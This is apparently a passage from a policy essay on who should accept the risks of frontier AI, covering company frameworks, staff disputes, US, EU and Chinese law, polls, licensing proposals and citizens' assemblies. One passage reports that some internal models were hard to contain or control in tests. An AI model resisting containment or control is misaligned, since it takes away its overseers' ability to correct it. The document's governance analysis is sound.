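The companies also change their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed its definition of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, which it had set at about twice the historical rate. Neither company gave a clear reason. Anthropic made a larger change in 2026, after the researchers had finished their scoring, but explained it at length.

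### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 the company removed that commitment. It now separates plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

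Anthropic defends giving up the promise by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay in defence of the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A company that can rewrite its own rules is not bound by them as a reactor operator is bound by a licence. But breaking a clear public promise would at least have been embarrassing, and the new policy makes that embarrassment less likely.

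Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

On 5 November 2026, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had seen a private version of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

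Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and it was cautious to declare the threshold met before a model had clearly crossed it.

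Once this threshold is crossed, an outsider must review any Risk Report on such models if the public version leaves out important information, but Anthropic does not have to stop. The Trust approves the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism. This gives the public much better information than a company's own assurance, but the reviewer cannot refuse the risk.

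On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses releases may still train new models or use them internally. Because Anthropic chose to pause, it can also decide when to resume.

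### Staff who disagreed

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

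A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, roughly 100 times the risk of death above which British officials would make a nuclear plant stop or change what it was doing. Hubinger's number is a personal judgement about AI from every developer, so it does not measure how much danger Anthropic adds. But it means that someone near the centre of the company's safety work thinks the risk is enormous. Coxon broadly agreed with Hubinger about the danger but had left Anthropic, while Hubinger was leading a team there.

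On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

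Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets, including some that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But evaluators such as METR depend on insiders who are willing to talk to them, and the three researchers feared that their colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework mentioned a policy for people who raise concerns but, unlike Anthropic's, did not promise to protect them from retaliation.

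The public knows least about models that companies have not released. In September, Altman asked people to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

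OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article does not establish how many employees share these fears, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to reporters. It does suggest that serious disagreement about accepting the risk can continue inside a company for some time before outsiders hear of it.

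### The companies' defence

AI companies have a serious answer to the charge that they are gambling with other people's lives. They argue that no single company started the AI race or can end it. If a careful company stopped, its rivals would still put people in danger, and fewer safety researchers would be working on the most advanced models. They conclude that it is better for careful companies to lead. If those companies succeed, AI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so holding back would also lead to deaths.

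Other developers would continue if one company stopped. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither joined the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their study. But a company that keeps developing AI also affects how fast its rivals move. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals would create a 10 per cent risk on their own. If a careful company joins, its safety research cuts their risk to 8 per cent, while its own models add 1 per cent, for a total of about 9. Joining then helps only if the extra competition adds less than one percentage point. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

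Companies also have more room to slow down than this defence suggests. Altman said in August that OpenAI was slowing down and acknowledged "some missteps" (ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026)), and Anthropic paused its releases three months later, although a short delay is easier than a permanent halt. The "others would build it" argument is strongest for a company that is only keeping up and weakest for the leader, because nobody else has yet built a model as capable as the leader's next one.

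Every company can make the same argument, so it supports common rules better than it supports leaving the decision to each company. Anthropic accepts this and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

Some evidence supports the claim that careful builders should lead. Anthropic scored highest in the SaferAI study, and it now publishes risk assessments and invites outsiders to criticise them. GovAI notes that company frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. A company with no advanced models would probably have had less influence on those rules.

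A company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. According to Hubinger, the company with the best framework had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Competition can also make a careful company less cautious, as when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of what rivals might do. Several companies may each believe that they are the responsible one, which again raises the problem of the unilateralist's curse.

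Altman defends the benefits most bluntly, telling Politico in October, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do and for people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, and that he ruled out accepting the gravest dangers, such as people seriously losing control of AI. He also rejected the idea that a single company should hold the technology and share out the gains.

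That is a reasonable position on ordinary harms, which societies tolerate from cars and the internet. For existential risk, it leaves open what chance of losing control is too high and who decides. Austin objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that nobody elected Altman to make the trade. Altman himself said in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). Under OpenAI's framework, though, the company's leaders accept the remaining risk on everyone's behalf.

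The benefits of AI may well be large enough to justify some danger, but they have to justify the danger of building it now rather than later and more safely. Whether they do depends on contested choices, such as how to value longer lives. Anthropic promises to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, which is useful because outsiders can then find fault with its reasoning. Even so, a company that earns money from going ahead is weighing the possible gains and deaths of other people.

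### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protect employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

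Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic raised more than 80,000 times that amount when it went public. The law also lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a developer could publish that it accepts a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still comply. No Californian official has the power under the law to refuse permission for a model.

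The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks to society, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, justify them, and not proceed if a model fails to meet them. But each company writes its own criteria, and the code allows criteria based mainly on what a model can do, so companies can again use a capability threshold in place of a risk threshold.

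Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to overrule a company's judgement by demanding safeguards, restricting a model's sale in the EU or having it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closest to letting an outsider refuse the risk, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Withdrawing a model from the European market also could not stop an American company from training and using a dangerous one in the United States.

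China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, so officials can refuse a release. But the rules deal largely with political and other harmful content, and they do not cover a company's internal research.

The main federal arrangement in the United States is an accord that the heads of the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Austin reports that it is voluntary and only "morally binding". Earlier that month, President Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry body to coordinate testing before release. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Austin points out that no public agency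 oversees the new body.

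## How the decision could be shared more widely

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still judge themselves under the industry body they are setting up. Many people, including some who run those companies, want someone else to make the final decisions about dangerous AI. That could be a regulator acting under national law, several governments acting together, or a citizens' assembly, in which organisers pick ordinary people by lot, brief them on a subject and ask for their recommendations.

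| Who decides | Whom they represent | Can they understand the risk? | How fast can they act? | Can they enforce a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Mainly their owners | Better than anyone | Within days | Only for their own models |
| A legislature and its regulator | One country's voters | If the regulator can hire experts | Years to pass a law, then weeks or months per model | Within that country |
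| Governments together | Their states, though many do not answer to their citizens | If they can inspect each other's work | Usually years | Only by putting pressure on each other |
| A world citizens' assembly | A sample of everybody | Well enough to judge the values at stake | Months | No |

### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults held this view, while 8 per cent said "too slowly". Austin cites a poll for the *Wall Street Journal* in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

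The wording of each question limits what its result can show. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a law, a boycott or no action. The *Wall Street Journal* result covers data centres as well as AI, and some people oppose data centres because of their electricity bills. Quinnipiac did mention slower development as a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see it as one.

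Most voters also do not treat the danger as urgent. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The 25 per cent in the headline thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. The headline may be unfair to them, because they might care a great deal but doubt that any politician can help.

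Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change it, but there might not be a smaller crisis before extinction.

Politicians can fairly read these polls as support for restraining the companies, and Congress could loosen the rules if voters later changed their minds. But the polls don't show that people have agreed to accept an existential risk. None of the questions asked whether people would accept a stated chance of extinction in return for stated benefits, as the Australian survey did, and only Americans were polled.

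### A licence to train

On 30 November 2026 the head of Anthropic outlined a possible law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants it to contain at least five things:

1. **Risk assessments:** companies would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing:** government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run.
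3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do.
4. **A waiting period:** for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing:** an agency could stop models from passing set levels of ability until safety and security had caught up.

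Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, points out that the power to block training and the limits on ability together come close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders published their own plan the same day. They also want limits that rise only as companies prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that they name no government role or means of enforcement.

The waiting period would delay AI progress less than it seems to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These model results are uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

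Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay postponed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. Both assessments may be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead while giving the world very little extra time.

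Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Delay could also cost lives. On the generous assumption that AI could end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a five-month delay at today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day would cost about 26 million lives:

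26 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.3%

The wait would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points, which is a small reduction for anyone who puts the risk at 5 or 10 per cent. But if companies spent the months making their models more capable and not safer, people would die because of the wait and the risk of extinction would be no lower.

Amodei would let the government block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", but doesn't say how large a risk would be unacceptable. He wants a defined procedure, to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given how little anyone can measure, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies. If Congress passed such a law without a risk threshold, however, the agency would end up choosing one. Tucker's conditions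 would leave that choice to elected politicians.

### Waiting for Congress

Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. When the heads of the AI companies visited the White House in September, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

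Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, though it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Kornbluh lists several narrower proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. Under the Beyer–Jacobs bill, government-assigned testers would check models before release or wide internal use.

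A legislature does not have to act quickly in each case if it has already given an agency the power to do so. The strength of oversight then depends largely on what happens when the agency misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one proposed framework because government evaluators could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. Under that rule, anyone who wanted weak oversight could get it by keeping the agency short of staff. According to Kornbluh, the government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

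Congress could reverse the default, so that no model goes ahead until the tests are finished. An underfunded agency would then block good models as well as bad ones, but the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more funding for it. There are only about five frontier developers in the United States, so the government could plausibly test all their models itself.

### Sacks's objection

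David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, his complaint is that large companies are asking for rules that small ones cannot afford, which is somewhat different from what happened to Japan's nuclear regulator. He describes the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and says they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs.

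Suppose complying costs $20 million per model. That would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $10 billion model but double the cost of a $20 million one. If the law covered only frontier models, as Amodei proposes, most start-ups would not have to pay this. Some smaller models may be dangerous too, since people can download them and remove the safeguards, but legislators could cover those by basing the threshold on what a model can do.

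The charge is stronger against the limits on ability. If nobody may pass a certain level until an agency is satisfied, the companies already at that level face less competition from newcomers. They would also have the data and experts that the agency needed, much as the banks did before 2008.

Other parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, though he favours a negligence rule over strict liability. The plan could still be right even if Anthropic would profit from it.

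Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Lawsuits are useful after ordinary accidents, but the threat of one cannot deter a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue.

To make capture harder, Kornbluh suggests that Congress give the agency its own source of money, set firm deadlines, and write default rules that take effect if the agency misses them. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the law. An agency may also face pressure from a government that wants to win a race. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so a president who wanted faster progress could replace a regulator who refused to approve a model. That is a good argument for leaving the states some power.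 A report commissioned by California's governor proposes letting the state order a dangerous model to shut down.

### Why rivals might slow down together

An American law would not bind a Chinese company. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that this problem can be overcome. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes.

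Suppose that a country values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 6 | 3 |

If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is better on average when:

10q > 6q + 3(1 − q), or q > 43%

Neither country has to be forced if each has enough confidence in the other. Landemore and Tang think that confidence could come from a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe.

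The result depends on the 6, the value a country places on racing ahead alone. If that value is 12 instead, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are worthless unless somebody can enforce them. A president who thinks that AI is fairly safe and that the winner will dominate the century may well choose 12. One who expects an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would choose a much lower number. So the countries' views of the risk also determine which game they are playing.

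The number of rivals also matters. If a country thinks each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent, which is high enough to make slowing down worthwhile in this example. With ten rivals, the chance falls to 35 per cent, which is too low.

### Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. A copy of the signature list by akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The letter is unusual because employees are asking outsiders to restrain their own employers, though they asked only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues chose not to sign.

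The American government has been inconsistent about controlling AI. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. But in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. None of this commits either country to slow AI development.

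Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. He opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

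Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If Amodei is right, slowing down in America could help a good deal, but if Lifland is right, it would mostly give China the lead unless the two countries had an agreement.

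An agreement between the United States and China would still leave out most of humanity. The two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's people, and many of those had no part in choosing their government. Other countries would also be safer if the agreement reduced the danger. But by agreeing to go more slowly, the two governments would also be accepting whatever risk remained, and the other 79 per cent would be exposed to it.

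In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) offer those countries a legal argument. They argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. Lawyers still dispute the exact force of that principle. Even if a court accepted the argument, it probably could not compel a great power to obey, as the Marshall Islands found when they sued over nuclear weapons.

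### A witness chosen by lot

Landemore and Tang do not think the evaluators now entering AI companies can reassure a rival government, because the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they use. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

The only trial on a world scale has been the Global Assembly of 2021. Organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world. Local groups recruited candidates near each one, and a second lottery chose the 100 members. They discussed the climate crisis online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. People with very different languages and schooling were able to deliberate together and agree on a text. But no government had promised to act on the declaration, and it had little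 visible effect on the negotiations.

National assemblies have had more effect when politicians committed themselves beforehand. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends discussing abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of them voted to allow it for any reason. The government then held a referendum, in which 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened others. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

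The usual objection, that ordinary people know too little about AI, applies to assessing risks but not to deciding whether to accept them. Nobody should ask a panel chosen by lottery whether a training method is safe. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on this division of work, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, so that officials could act quickly in an emergency within what citizens had approved. Setting limits in advance also answers much of the complaint that assemblies are slow.

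The members would still depend on whoever briefed them, and this is more of a problem for AI than for abortion. An assembly that heard only from researchers who put the risk of extinction at 20 per cent would probably set different limits from one that heard only from those who call it science fiction. The organisers would have to let both sides choose witnesses. An AI assembly would also need to meet again as the evidence changed. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* gives the hypothetical example of a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that dismissed climate change as a long-term problem. Politicians could have quoted its verdict for decades.

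A small assembly also cannot settle a close question. With 100 members, chance alone could easily move a vote by 10 percentage points either way, so a result of 55 to 45 would not show what most people in the world would decide after the same briefing. About 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government might not consider such an assembly neutral, and it might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

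In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore suggests that AI companies first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies and a world assembly could later confirm or replace it. AI companies have tried smaller versions of this. Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and Meta brought almost 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about bullying in virtual reality.

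Landemore admits that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. It would leave out people without internet access, and the AI models might distort everyone else's answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. The companies would also be running the consultation about their own limits. She expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. That could help over decades, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model next month.

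### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

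The two conditions correspond to assessing a risk and accepting it, and under the statement the default is refusal until both are met. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, released at the same time, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development.

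Scientists clearly do not agree today that it is safe, since many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a serious chance of extinction or something as bad. Agreement may be harder to judge later, because the statement sets no threshold for either condition and names nobody to decide whether they are met. "Public buy-in" could mean a majority of Americans, or the solid majority of humanity that Häggström asks for.

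A government would also have to define what it was banning. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the law would have to stop some earlier step. Sanders and Casar chose recursive self-improvement, but Amodei points out that this covers a wide range of work, from AI that writes code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to AI that designs its successor without human help. A ban on all of it would stop much ordinary research, while a narrow ban might let a company get close to superintelligence through a series of permitted steps.

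On the same generous assumption, an open-ended prohibition would lose 62 million lives for each year of delay, more than a 90-day wait would. Each year would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many. The first few years might well do that if researchers used them to learn how to control AI, but later years might not, particularly if the prohibition kept researchers from studying more advanced systems. Legislators could require a review every few years, with the burden of proof still on the builders.

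### Protecting people who lose the vote

Whichever body approved a project, some people would face the risk against their will. One way to protect them is to require approval from more than one body. Suppose that a legislature and a citizens' assembly would each approve 20 per cent of projects that are too dangerous and 80 per cent of those worth the risk. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree gives:

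dangerous projects approved: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

worthwhile projects approved: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Requiring a second approval blocks four-fifths of the dangerous projects that the legislature alone would have let through. It also gives people who oppose a project a second chance to stop it. But it raises the rejection rate for worthwhile projects from 20 to 36 per cent. The builders of those rejected could improve the safety case and apply again.

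If the same few experts advised both bodies, the bodies' mistakes would not be independent, and the second approval would add much less. People who would die without the technology are also a minority, and for some of them, permission to apply again in two years would be the same as a refusal.
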